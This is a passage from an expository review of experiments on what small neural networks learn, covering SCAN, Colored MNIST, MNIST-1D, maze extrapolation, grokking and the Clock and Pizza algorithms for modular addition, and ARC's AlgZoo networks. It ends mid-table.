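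Two groups of critics argue that the network falls short even within those limits. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) gave the trained network 100 new instructions in the language from the human study, varying which words and colours stood for what. It got 51 of the instructions right every time, 24 some of the time and 25 never. It could learn a word that means "repeat *n* times" when *n* was between 2 and 8, the range in its training, but not when *n* was 1 or 9. They also trained a new network without any rules of length 4, and it could not reliably learn to repeat something four times, although it had practised with shorter and longer rules. However, they didn't give their new instructions to people, and some of the network's wrong answers are what one gets by applying the functions in a different order. It is therefore unclear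 how much better people would do, though probably few would struggle with "repeat once".

Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, questioned how new the test languages were. Of the 200 languages set aside for validation, 179 had a set of functions that also occurred in training under different names. Lake and Baroni had kept the language used in the human study out of training, even under different names, so this criticism doesn't apply to their comparison with people. But Woydt and colleagues also found validation languages on which the network got only 41% to 54% of instructions right.

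Researchers have also tested prompted language models on these tasks. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) gave 14 worked examples to a version of GPT-3. The examples showed how to break a long command into shorter ones and solve those first. The model scored at least 99% on every SCAN test, including length. It scored 16% when the examples showed step-by-step reasoning without this breakdown, so the people who wrote the prompt had supplied a good part of the method. On the task from the human study, GPT-4 scored 58%, according to supplementary results from Lake and Baroni that Goodale and Mascarenhas cite. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* also reports that large language models can combine new concepts from examples in a prompt without being trained specifically to do so.

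These models are old, and their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The scores also can't settle the original question, since SCAN has been on the internet since 2017 and the models may have seen its answers in training. Length has remained a problem for models that researchers train further on SCAN. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026), accuracy fell as answers grew longer, whether the model learned from correct answers or from rewards.

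### Whether solving SCAN shows a general ability

Well before anyone had solved SCAN, some people doubted that it measured the right thing. Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018), in *Jump to better conclusions*, pointed out that a network can translate a SCAN command one phrase at a time, without keeping track of the actions it has already produced. When they removed the connections that fed each action back into their networks, the networks still scored 100% on the random test.

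Then they reversed the task, so that a network is given the actions and has to write a command that would produce them. This is harder because several commands may fit. Four left turns, for example, could be "turn around left" or "turn opposite left twice", and a network that starts one of these has to keep track of which. With the connections, one network scored 99.8% on a random test of the reversed task. Without them it scored 51.2%. On the "turn left" test, the version without the connections did better on SCAN (90.8% against 59.1%) but much worse on the reversed task (16.9% against 55.9%). A design can therefore score higher on SCAN because it lacks an ability that other translation tasks require.

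A more basic objection is that no score could answer Fodor and Pylyshyn. They accepted that a neural network could be made to behave systematically, but they wanted an explanation of why minds that understand "John saw Mary" always understand "Mary saw John". A network that has merely practised both sentences doesn't provide one. Goodale and Mascarenhas press this point. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) makes a related distinction between systematic answers, which are all that SCAN tests, and systematic internal representations.

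That objection is fair as a reading of the 1988 argument, but SCAN can still help answer the more practical question of whether one ability lies behind success on all the tests. The results show fairly clearly that no single ability does. A network that gets 99.78% on new combinations of a word and 0% on longer commands has learned to combine parts in some ways but not in general.

### Colored MNIST

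Unlike SCAN, which leaves combinations out of training, Colored MNIST trains on images whose color is a misleading clue to the label, then reverses the link between color and label at test. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues introduced it in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), using MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images.

The network has to classify each digit as below 5 or not. The researchers first change a quarter of the labels at random, so a network that reads every digit correctly will agree with the label only 75% of the time. Then they colour each digit red or green, so that the colour matches the label in 80% of one group of training images, 90% of another group of the same size, and only 10% of the test images.

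| Rule | Accuracy in training | Accuracy at test |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the shape | 75% | 75% |
| Follow the colour | 85% | 10% |
| What ordinary training produced | 87.4% | 17.1% |

Ordinary training produced a network that relied mostly on colour. It scored above 85% in training because it had also memorised some individual images. The same kind of network scored 73.0% at test when the images were grey, so it could learn the shapes, but learning them gave little benefit in training when colour was available.

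Relying on colour is arguably reasonable, because ordinary training mixes the two groups of training images, and colour is the better clue when they are combined. The only evidence against colour is that its reliability differs between the groups, while shape is equally reliable in both. The researchers' method uses this difference by looking for a rule that works equally well in both groups, and it scored 66.9% at test.

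### MNIST-1D and the shuffled control

MNIST is less useful for comparing types of network, because nearly all of them do well on it. Even logistic regression, which only adds up weighted inputs, reaches 94% accuracy. *Scaling down Deep Learning* (Greydanus, 2020) introduced a smaller and harder replacement called MNIST-1D. Each example is a line of 40 numbers instead of a 784-pixel image, and the dataset has 4,000 examples for training and 1,000 for testing.

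A program generates the examples from ten templates, one for each digit, with 12 points each. For each example, it pads a template with extra points, shifts it to a random position, stretches it, adds noise and a slope, smooths the result and reduces it to 40 points. A test example therefore has a shape the model saw in training, but in a new combination of position, size and noise.

Greydanus tested each type of network on the dataset as generated and on a version with the 40 positions shuffled:

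| | Original order | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 32% | 32% |
| Fully connected network | 68% | 68% |
| Convolutional network | 94% | 56% |
| Recurrent network | 91% | 57% |
| Human expert | 96% | about 30% |

A convolutional network applies the same small detector at every position along the line, so it can learn a piece of a digit in one place and recognise it in another. This would explain why it beats the fully connected network, which has to learn each position separately. But the scores in the first column don't rule out other explanations, such as the convolutional network being easier to train or better at classification in general.

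The shuffle can separate these explanations because it changes only which numbers are neighbours. It rearranges the 40 numbers in every example in the same way, so it could be undone by anyone who knew the rearrangement. A fully connected network's design does not depend on which numbers are neighbours, and its score stays at 68%, which confirms that the shuffled task contains as much information as before. The convolutional network drops by 38 percentage points and ends up behind. Its advantage must have come from the order of the numbers, and its design becomes a handicap when that order is meaningless.

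Shuffling makes it useless both to look at neighbouring points together and to reuse a detector in different places, so it can't show which of these uses of the order matters. In another experiment on the same data, Greydanus used a gentler control to study "lottery tickets", which are small parts of a large network that train unusually well by themselves. The control reversed every line from end to end, which moves the points but keeps neighbours together. The ticket kept its advantage over an ordinary network. Shuffling hurt the ticket much more. The surviving weights in the ticket's first layer were also next to one another far more often than chance would predict. These results suggest that part of the ticket's advantage came from connecting neighbouring points.

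### Mazes and the choice of what to vary

An experimenter who tests only one kind of change may happen to pick one that the network can handle. Researchers had trained networks on small mazes and found that the networks could solve much larger ones if allowed to repeat their calculation more times. This seemed to be good evidence that the networks had learned a general method. Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues tested the idea more widely in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, presented at AAAI 2026.

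Knutson and colleagues examined two networks, DT-Net and PI-Net, that had trained only on 9 × 9 mazes with no loops, in which the starting point was always a dead end. Earlier tests had changed the size of the mazes but kept the other two features the same. Knutson and colleagues varied each feature separately.

| Change | DT-Net | PI-Net |
|---|---|---|
| Larger mazes, up to 99 × 99 | Solved every test maze | Nearly perfect up to 59 × 59, then worse |
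| A start with more than one way out (9 × 9) | Fell from 100% to 72% | Fell from 100% to 94% |
| Loops in the maze | Fell rapidly as loops were added | Fell in nearly the same way |

Extra repetitions made the large mazes solvable but didn't help with the other two changes.

DT-Net's failures on loops suggest that it was using dead-end filling, a simple method that blocks off every dead end in a maze, then any new dead ends this creates, until only the route remains. The method works in a maze of any size without loops. A loop contains no dead end, so the method wrongly leaves it in the answer, as DT-Net did. Across 143,000 mazes of various sizes, with and without loops, DT-Net's output matched dead-end filling 98.8% of the time, including many cases where both were wrong.

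In a maze without loops, finding the shortest route and filling in the dead ends always give the same answer. Larger mazes of this kind are harder, but even a perfect score at 99 × 99 could not show which rule the model had learned, whereas one small maze with a loop could.

Dead-end filling doesn't fully describe the network either, though only the third test showed this. Dead-end filling would still work when the start has several ways out, but DT-Net failed 28% of the time in that case.

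Adding even a very small number of loops to the training mazes greatly improved overall accuracy. But as the researchers added more, the new networks generalized less well to larger mazes, and their answers no longer matched any method that the researchers could identify. The more varied training would therefore have looked harmful in a test of maze size alone, but successful in a test of loops alone.

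### Seeds, unfair tests and tailored methods

One training run can be misleading because the same design may do well or badly depending on its random starting weights and on settings that have little to do with the question. Bastings and colleagues repeated the "jump" test with different settings and stopped training when accuracy on a separate validation set was highest. Their best network averaged 12.5%, ten times the score Lake and Baroni had reported, with a spread of 6.6 points across only three runs. On "turn left", the same design varied by almost 17 points. Experimenters should therefore repeat each run and report the spread. They should also choose settings using validation examples that resemble the training data, as Bastings and colleagues did, because settings chosen on the withheld cases would be fitted to the test.

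Picking the best of many runs weakens a positive result more than a negative one. Lake and Baroni reported that the best of 180 designs scored 1.2%, and because that selection favours the networks, it makes their failure more convincing. In 2023 they reported that the most systematic of ten runs was perfect, but readers also need to know how the other nine did.

A test may also be unfair because the training data don't determine the answer. In SCAN's "jump" test, "jump" might combine with other words just as "run" does, or it might be a special command that always stands alone, and the training examples fit both. Lake and Baroni recognised this problem and added a few combined "jump" commands to the training set. With eight of them, their best network for this test got 38.3% of the remaining combinations right, and with 32 it got 88.4%. In the experiments by Bastings and colleagues, a single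 added command raised average accuracy from 12.5% to 58.2%. Much of the original failure may therefore have been a lack of evidence that "jump" was a verb like the others. That doesn't explain all of it, because a learner that had grasped the rule for "twice" would hardly need 32 examples to apply it to a new verb.

A fairer design shows each word in some combinations and withholds others. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) describes a follow-up to SCAN in which networks were trained on "jump", "around" and "right" in other commands and then had to interpret "jump around right". They did considerably better than on the original test, but not as well as a learner that had mastered the rules would. Ambiguous tests can still measure inductive bias, as the question about "zup" did for people, but the experimenter can't mark one of the answers as wrong.

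A third danger is that researchers design methods to pass a test once it becomes well known. Lake and Baroni warned in their first SCAN paper that special devices for copying or for handling new words might solve SCAN but be of little use elsewhere. *Compositional Generalization for Primitive Substitutions* (2019) presents an architecture built for swapping one basic word for another, and reports that it beat people on the part of the 14-example task that tests such swaps. Such a result confirms what the designers already knew, that the built-in assumption fits the task.

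A method's advantage can disappear when the test changes. According to *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025), one method that creates extra training examples by recombining old ones scored 82% on SCAN's "jump" and "around right" tests, but less than 52% on versions designed to make the training and test combinations as different as possible. Greydanus found something similar when he used MNIST-1D to optimise a network's activation function, the formula that turns each neuron's total input into its output. The new function easily beat the standard ones on MNIST-1D, but its final results on MNIST and on a set of small colour photographs were only average.

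The best protection is to write new separating cases after the method is finished. This takes little work for a toy task, because a program can generate as many cases as needed. Goodale and Mascarenhas ran Lake and Baroni's own code with random seeds 1 to 100 to find the 25 instructions that the network always got wrong.

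## What small networks trained on arithmetic compute

Knutson and colleagues' maze network made the same mistakes as a method that fills in dead ends, so they could infer that it was probably using that method. A network that always answers correctly makes no mistakes to compare, so researchers have to examine its weights and internal activity instead. They have done this most thoroughly for modular addition.

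Modular addition gives the remainder after dividing *a* + *b* by a fixed number *p*, called the modulus. On a clock the modulus is 12, so four hours after 11 is 3. Since *a* and *b* are whole numbers from 0 to *p* − 1, there are only *p*<sup>2</sup> possible pairs, and an experimenter can list them all, train a network on some and test it on the rest.

### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers on tables of this kind. They gave every number its own arbitrary symbol, so the symbols did not show that 5 comes after 4, and a network could learn how the numbers relate only from the equations. One network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97. It got nearly all of its training examples right within 1,000 steps, but showed very little sign of solving the held-out cases until about 100,000 steps and took close to a million to get nearly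 all of them right. Power and colleagues named this late jump from memorising to generalising *grokking*.

Anyone who tested that network after 10,000 steps would have concluded that it could only memorise. A low score on held-out cases may therefore mean only that training ended too early.

The delay depends heavily on the size of the dataset. When networks learned to combine rearrangements of five objects from roughly 25% to 30% of the table, removing another 1% of the data raised the typical time to generalise by 40% to 50%. With much more data, accuracy on the training and held-out cases rose almost together. Grokking is therefore most pronounced close to the smallest dataset from which the network can generalise. For some rules, such as *x*<sup>3</sup> + *xy*<sup>2</sup> + *y* modulo 97, the networks never generalised in the time allowed, even with 95% of the table.

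Grokking alone doesn't show that a network has learned an algorithm. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, induced it on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it even in linear regression, which has no hidden layers where a mechanism could form.

### The Fourier algorithm

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied what a network has learned when it groks. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 sums modulo 113, and it solved nearly all the others after about 10,000 passes through the training data. They analysed its internal workings and concluded that it places the numbers around a circle and adds them by rotation.

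The same procedure is easier to follow with *p* = 7, *a* = 5 and *b* = 4:

1. The network turns each number into a point on a circle. The number *a* goes to the angle 2π*ka*/*p*, which the network represents by its cosine and sine. The whole number *k* is the *frequency*, the number of times the points go round the circle as *a* counts from 0 to *p*. With *k* = 1, the number 5 becomes (−0.22, −0.97) and 4 becomes (−0.90, −0.43).
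2. It combines the two points by multiplication. Writing *w* for 2π*k*/*p*, the school formulas are cos *w*(*a* + *b*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*, and sin *w*(*a* + *b*) = sin *wa* cos *wb* + cos *wa* sin *wb*. Here they give (−0.22, 0.97), which is the point for 2.
3. It scores every possible answer *c* by how close its point is to the result, using cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*). It answers with the highest-scoring *c*.

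| Possible answer *c* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

The wrapping round takes care of itself, because 9 and 2 are the same point on a circle with seven positions.

One frequency is enough in principle, because the correct answer scores 1 at every frequency and wrong answers score less. But with *p* = 113 the points are so close together that two wrong answers always score about 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores from several frequencies. Nanda and colleagues' main network used 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The answer 8 places above the correct one scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but averages only 0.28 over all five.

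### Evidence for the algorithm

The first clue was how regular the network's weights were. A Fourier transform breaks a list of numbers into waves of different frequencies. When Nanda and colleagues applied one to the weights that represent the input numbers, only six of the 56 possible frequencies had substantial strength, and the later layers made significant use of only five. The matrix that turns the activity of the 512 neurons into answer scores consisted almost entirely of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of those five frequencies. Either cos *w*(*a* + *b*) or sin *w*(*a* + *b*) explained at least 93% of the variation in the activity that fed into each pattern.

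These are correlations, and a pattern can be present in a network without affecting its answers. The researchers therefore also used *ablation*, removing or overwriting part of a network to see whether its behaviour depends on that part. They measured the effect on the *loss*, the error that training is meant to reduce. The loss is near zero when the network gives the right answers with high confidence.

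| Change to the trained network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 neurons with formulas for waves of a single frequency | 0.00000025 |
| Remove everything but the five frequencies from the scores | 0.00000007 |
| Keep only the neuron activity that feeds the ten patterns | 0.00000012 |
| Remove only the neuron activity that feeds the ten patterns | 5.27 |

The improvements in the third and fourth rows hardly matter, despite the large percentages, because the loss was already so small. The last row is much stronger evidence, because without those ten patterns the network does worse than guessing evenly among 113 answers, which gives a loss of about 4.73. The ablations, which could have gone the other way, show that the network depends on these frequencies and needs little else. They give less evidence about how it carries out the multiplication in step 2.

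### What happens before the jump

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could look for it in earlier versions of the same network, using two measures of progress. *Restricted loss* is the loss when only the five frequencies remain in the scores, and it falls as the algorithm starts to work. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training examples when those frequencies are removed, and it rises as the network stops relying on memory.

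For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised its examples and did not use the five frequencies. From then until about pass 9,400, the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat, but the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall. The network was gradually switching from memory to the algorithm, even on examples it already got right. Only then did the test loss fall suddenly, as the memorised solution disappeared. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes the earlier poor performance to noise from the memorised solution interfering with the algorithm.

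A behavioural test at pass 9,000 would have shown that the network failed on new sums, although most of the mechanism for solving them was already there. This is the clearest case in which examining a network's internals reveals something that a complete list of its right and wrong answers would miss. However, the researchers could not have used these measures to predict the jump, because the measures use the five frequencies of the finished network and can be calculated only after training ends. Nanda and colleagues also say they have no general way to predict when the jump will come.

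They attribute the switch largely to *weight decay*, a routine part of training that keeps shrinking a network's weights. The algorithm needs smaller weights than a memorised table does, so weight decay favours it. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) also treats grokking as a competition between a memorising mechanism and a generalising one. Nanda and colleagues' networks never grokked without weight decay or another form of regularisation, which covers any method that discourages complicated solutions. But Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their division example, so it isn't always necessary. Their network trained on small random batches of examples, which may have had a similar effect.

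### The clock and the pizza

Nanda and colleagues' algorithm is now usually called the Clock, after *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023). That paper reported that similar networks can learn a second algorithm from the same data and be just as accurate. Both kinds of network were one-layer transformers trained on sums modulo 59. They differed in *attention*, the part of a transformer that sets how much to take from each input. One kind could learn to adjust its attention, as usual, while the other's was fixed so that both inputs always counted equally.

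With attention fixed, a network has no easy way to multiply its two inputs. Zhong and colleagues found that it averages the two points instead, which gives the point halfway between them:

cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) × (cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2)).

The part in the second bracket depends only on *a* + *b*. For any given answer, all the midpoints therefore lie on one line through the centre of the circle, and the network only needs to work out which line it is on. Each answer has its own pair of opposite slices around such a line, hence the name Pizza. The network can do this with absolute values, which are easy to build from ordinary neurons, because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is roughly cos 2*t*. The final score for an answer *c* is approximately

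|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*).

This is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on the difference between the inputs. With *p* = 7 and *k* = 1, four pairs of numbers have the answer 2, ignoring order:

| Pair | Difference | Clock's score for 2 | Pizza's score for 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 and 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 0 and 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.62 |
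| 3 and 6 | 3 | 1 | 0.22 |

The factor is the same for every *c*, so it never changes which answer scores highest. No input therefore separates the two algorithms by their answers alone. But their scores differ, so anyone who can see the scores can compare the algorithms without examining the network's internals.

When Zhong and colleagues made this comparison, the scores varied strongly with *a* − *b* in the fixed-attention network but not in the ordinary one. They also reduced each network to one of its circles at a time. For the fixed-attention network, the Pizza formula then explained about 99% of the variation in the scores, and the Clock formula about 75%.

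The Pizza method has a weakness that provides a further test. On a real clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so the midpoint can't distinguish their sums, 8 and 10. With an odd modulus no two points are exactly opposite, but some nearly are, and a network using the Pizza method with a single circle should fail on those pairs. With one circle left, the fixed-attention network's accuracy was 32.8% overall and zero at particular differences between the inputs. With three circles it reached 91.4%, because pairs that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. The ordinary network scored 100% with three circles.

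The researchers then varied how much of the learned attention a network could use, from none to all. Networks learned Pizza at low settings and Clock at high ones, with a fairly sharp boundary between them, and wider networks needed more attention to learn Clock. Some networks seemed to mix the two.

Most of their networks fitted neither description. Of the one-layer networks that solved every validation example, only 34% arranged their numbers in circles by the paper's strict standard. Among those with two to four layers, 6% to 12% did. The others used lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later work. A researcher who had analyzed only one circular network could not have known how unusual it was.

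### Whether they are really two algorithms

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that both are versions of one more general method. It compares this method to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which is about finding a number from its remainders. For example, several numbers below 91 leave 3 when divided by 7, and several leave 10 when divided by 13, but only 10 does both.

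In their account, each frequency supplies an approximate list of this kind. At frequency 14 with *p* = 113, numbers that are 8 apart are neighbours on the circle, so the neurons for that frequency narrow the answer down to the correct number and those 8 places away, 16 places away, and so on. Other frequencies have different neighbours, and only the correct answer ranks highly for all of them. The theory predicts that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. McCracken and colleagues' results matched this prediction in Clock networks, Pizza networks and simpler networks without attention.

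This doesn't contradict Zhong and colleagues. Two programs can follow the same general plan but differ in the details, so whether they count as one algorithm depends on how detailed the description is.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the details differ little. They trained 703 networks of each of four designs and recorded which pair of inputs activated each neuron most strongly. In both the fixed-attention and learned-attention networks, the two numbers in the pair were usually equal or nearly equal, and the distributions of these pairs were almost the same. They also examined one of Zhong and colleagues' own Clock networks. The input to a group of its neurons formed a filled disc, as the Pizza algorithm predicts, rather than the circle expected from a Clock. They conclude that the Clock is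 possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

Their evidence is strong against the idea that attention does all the multiplying in these networks, but weaker as evidence that the two kinds of network are the same. Their tests found statistically significant differences between the two kinds on every measure. The gap was small for the most activating inputs, but they labeled it "very strong" in their table for Zhong and colleagues' measure of whether the two inputs affect the scores in the same way. They also noticed that some neurons in the networks with learned attention respond directly to *a* + *b*, as neurons in a Clock would. The remaining dispute is largely about whether a difference of degree should count as a different algorithm.

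### Why training finds waves

*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that showing waves can do addition doesn't explain why training would produce them. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for a simpler network without attention, in which every neuron receives the sum of the two inputs' weights.

After training with *p* = 23, each of the network's 512 neurons had settled on a single frequency. Its input weights followed a cosine wave shifted by some angle φ, and its output weights followed a wave of the same frequency shifted by 2φ. The doubling matters because of what happens when a neuron squares its input, which is the case that most of their theory covers. The neuron then computes

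(cos(*wa* + φ) + cos(*wb* + φ))<sup>2</sup> = 2 cos<sup>2</sup>(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) × (1 + cos(*w*(*a* + *b*) + 2φ)).

Multiplying this by the output weight, cos(*wc* + 2φ), gives a useful part that doesn't depend on φ and some noise that does. If the neurons for one frequency have shifts spread evenly round the circle, the noise cancels, leaving

cos<sup>2</sup>(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) × cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*).

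This is the Pizza score with a square in place of the absolute value. When the network adds up all the frequencies, the numbers 2*a* and 2*b* also get smaller peaks. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, the correct answer 2 still scores highest, at 1.25, while 3 and 1 (2*a* and 2*b* modulo 7) score about 0.38 and the rest score −0.5.

He and colleagues also explain why each neuron ends up with a particular frequency. Its random starting weights contain a little of every frequency, and the one that begins strongest and best aligned grows fastest during training until it dominates. The frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 therefore result from the random starting weights of one training run, but networks use waves across many runs.

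The theory relies on simplifications, including squared activity and small starting weights. The researchers also trained on the complete table in most of their experiments, which makes training more stable but leaves no held-out cases. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* raises a further problem with an earlier theory, which started by breaking the weights into waves and so assumed that waves were the right thing to look for. The paper instead tries to derive the waves from the statistics of the training examples.

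### The choice of task and of coordinates

Modular addition is an unusually favourable case. Mathematicians already knew that representing numbers as waves turns addition into rotation, so researchers had a good idea of what to look for once the first regular patterns appeared. On some other rules, Power and colleagues' networks only memorised their training examples, which left no general algorithm to find. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis took much manual effort and that their progress measures apply only to this task. Their success is therefore weak evidence that the same approach would work on a task whose mathematics nobody had worked out, and it does not show whether large language models add this way.

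An earlier study of modular multiplication, a closely related task, reported that its transformers used every frequency, with no clear pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) shows that the pattern is simple once the numbers are reordered. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 run 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 before they repeat. Since 2 is 3<sup>2</sup> and 6 is 3<sup>3</sup>, their product is 3<sup>5</sup>, which is 5. This order turns multiplication into addition of exponents and makes the network's waves visible. When an analyst finds no simple mechanism, the reason may therefore be the analyst's choices, such as how to order the numbers, rather than the network itself.

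An analyst can also find a mechanism that others later reject, even when the networks are perfectly accurate and the rule is known. *A Toy Model of Universality* extended the Fourier algorithm to other mathematical operations, including combining rearrangements of a list. According to McCracken and colleagues, another team later examined networks trained on rearrangements under identical conditions and found a different mechanism, based on sorting the rearrangements into groups.

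### How much solutions vary

Huang and Rajan (2026) trained 3,400 networks to measure how well one network can represent others, and reported the results in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*. In an article for Harvard's Kempner Institute, they call the variation among networks that have learned the same task equally well *solution degeneracy*. The tasks come from neuroscience: storing binary signals, comparing two values after a delay, generating a sine wave and tracking a position from a series of movements. For each setting, they trained 50 networks to the same level of error and compared them in three ways.

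The researchers tested behaviour by giving the networks sequences twice as long as those in training and measuring how much the responses varied. They also compared how internal activity changed over time in each network. To compare weights, they first matched up the neurons, because the numbering of neurons is arbitrary, and then measured the distance between the networks' connections.

| What the researchers increased | Internal activity | Weights | Behaviour on longer sequences |
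|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the task | More alike | Less alike | More alike |
| Feature learning | More alike | Less alike | Less alike |
| Width of the network | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Regularisation | More alike | More alike | More alike |

Feature learning is how far a network changes its internal activity to suit the task, rather than relying on whatever its random starting weights provide. Its effect on behaviour is the least certain entry in the table. Huang and Rajan write at one point that stronger feature learning makes behaviour more consistent, but the experiment's heading, its figure caption and the explanation that follows all give the opposite result.

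The first row is a problem for anyone who uses minimum viable datasets to study mechanisms. Harder tasks can be solved in fewer ways, so networks that solve them tend to work alike. Simplifying a task to make its networks easier to interpret may therefore also make each network less typical. Training many networks helps, and using wider ones may help too, but in Zhong and colleagues' experiments, changing the width could switch a network from one algorithm to the other.

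Comparing networks at the three levels can also lead to different conclusions. Networks with very different weights may have similar activity, and Huang and Rajan stress that similar activity on the training task doesn't guarantee similar behaviour on new inputs. Examining a network's internals therefore can't replace testing it on separating cases. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) did both. It found that networks that had learned the same task behaved differently on inputs beyond the training range, and it related those differences to the methods the networks used.

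Even a large sample of networks includes only the solutions that ordinary training tends to find. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) trained networks one after another and penalised each for activity similar to that of earlier networks. The later networks solved the same tasks in ways that standard training had not produced. Most networks hold a memory in a stable pattern of activity, but these held it in activity that kept changing. They sometimes did better on difficult inputs unlike those in training.

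## How completely a very small network can be explained

Nanda and colleagues worked out which waves their modular-addition network relies on, but they did not calculate its expected accuracy from its weights. That calculation would be a strict test of an explanation, because an explanation that left out anything important would give the wrong figure.

In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on keeping advanced AI systems under control, published *AlgZoo*, a set of networks for this kind of test. It contains recurrent networks and transformers that perform simple algorithmic tasks and have between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The largest network that ARC's researchers believe they more or less understand has 32 parameters. They put a lot of effort into understanding one with 432 but failed.

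### Finding the second-largest number

ARC has spent most of its time on recurrent networks that read a list of numbers and output the position of the second largest. For 0.5, 2.0, 1.2 and 0.3, the correct answer is the third position. The inputs are drawn at random from a standard normal distribution, so the supply of examples is unlimited.

A network with *d* neurons reads *n* numbers, *x*<sub>0</sub> to *x*<sub>*n*−1</sub>, one at a time. Its activity *h* starts at zero and changes with each number:

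*h*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = ReLU(*W*<sup>hh</sup>*h*<sub>*t*</sub> + *W*<sup>hi</sup>*x*<sub>*t*</sub>)

scores = *W*<sup>oh</sup>*h*<sub>*n*</sub>

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. *W*<sup>hi</sup> holds the weights from the input to the neurons, *W*<sup>hh</sup> those from the neurons to one another, and *W*<sup>oh</sup> those from the neurons to the scores. The network's output is the position with the highest score. The network has *d* + *d*<sup>2</sup> + *nd* parameters.

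| Neurons | Numbers in the list | Parameters | Accuracy | Accuracy of a version built by hand | ARC's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% | 100% | Fully understood |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | 99.99% | More or less understood |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | 99%, with 22 neurons | Not understood |

### Two yardsticks for an explanation

For ARC, explaining a network means producing a *mechanistic estimate*, an estimate of its accuracy deduced from its weights instead of measured by running it on samples. The estimate can be very crude. Someone who knows only that a network chooses among ten positions can estimate that it will be right 10% of the time. For the 432-parameter network, that estimate is off by 85 percentage points.

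ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates the difference between deducing and sampling. Suppose there is a rough argument that a network's average output is 0, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested, out of 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible inputs. A sampler would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator would estimate it as 100/2<sup>*n*</sup>, because without a reason to expect the same output on the untested inputs, it keeps the estimate of 0 for them. If the network does always output 1, ARC expects there to be a short explanation of why, and the estimator needs that explanation to get the right answer.

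ARC's more practical standard compares a mechanistic estimate with sampling that uses the same amount of computation. Sampling is hard to beat for the 432-parameter network. An estimate from 10,000 runs on random inputs would typically be off by about 0.2 percentage points, and the runs would take roughly 29 million multiplications, which is very little for a modern computer.

A method could appear to succeed by always printing "95.3%", so ARC measures each method's average error over many versions of a network, made either by adding noise to the weights or by retraining from different random starts.

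The other measure, *surprise accounting*, assesses whether an explanation is complete. An outcome with a probability of 1 in 2<sup>*k*</sup> carries *k* bits of surprise, so finding that a weight is positive, when it was equally likely to be negative, carries one bit. The total is the surprise in every check the explanation relies on, plus any surprise that remains in the network's accuracy once the explanation is known.

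ARC considers a network fully understood when this total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. For example, if only one in a million random settings of the weights would perform as well, training supplied about 20 bits. If the total is much larger than that, some things the explanation treats as coincidences still have a common cause.

### The network with ten parameters

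With two numbers, the second largest is the smaller one. Let Δ be the score for the second position minus the score for the first. The network is right if Δ is positive whenever *x*<sub>0</sub> is larger than *x*<sub>1</sub>, and negative whenever *x*<sub>0</sub> is smaller.

ARC first rescaled the neurons, which does not change the network's answers, so that the input weights became +1 and −1. The weights between the neurons then have the form

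*W*<sup>hh</sup> = (−*p*, *q*; *r*, −*s*),

where the semicolon separates the two rows, *p* and *s* are between 0 and 1, and *q* and *r* are at least 1. The output weights make the first neuron lower Δ by some positive factor *A* and the second raise it by some positive factor *B*.

Each neuron is either active or at zero, and while that pattern stays the same, Δ is a plain weighted sum of the two inputs. When *x*<sub>0</sub> is positive, working through the equations gives three regions:

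| Where *x*<sub>1</sub> lies | Active neurons | Δ |
|---|---|---|
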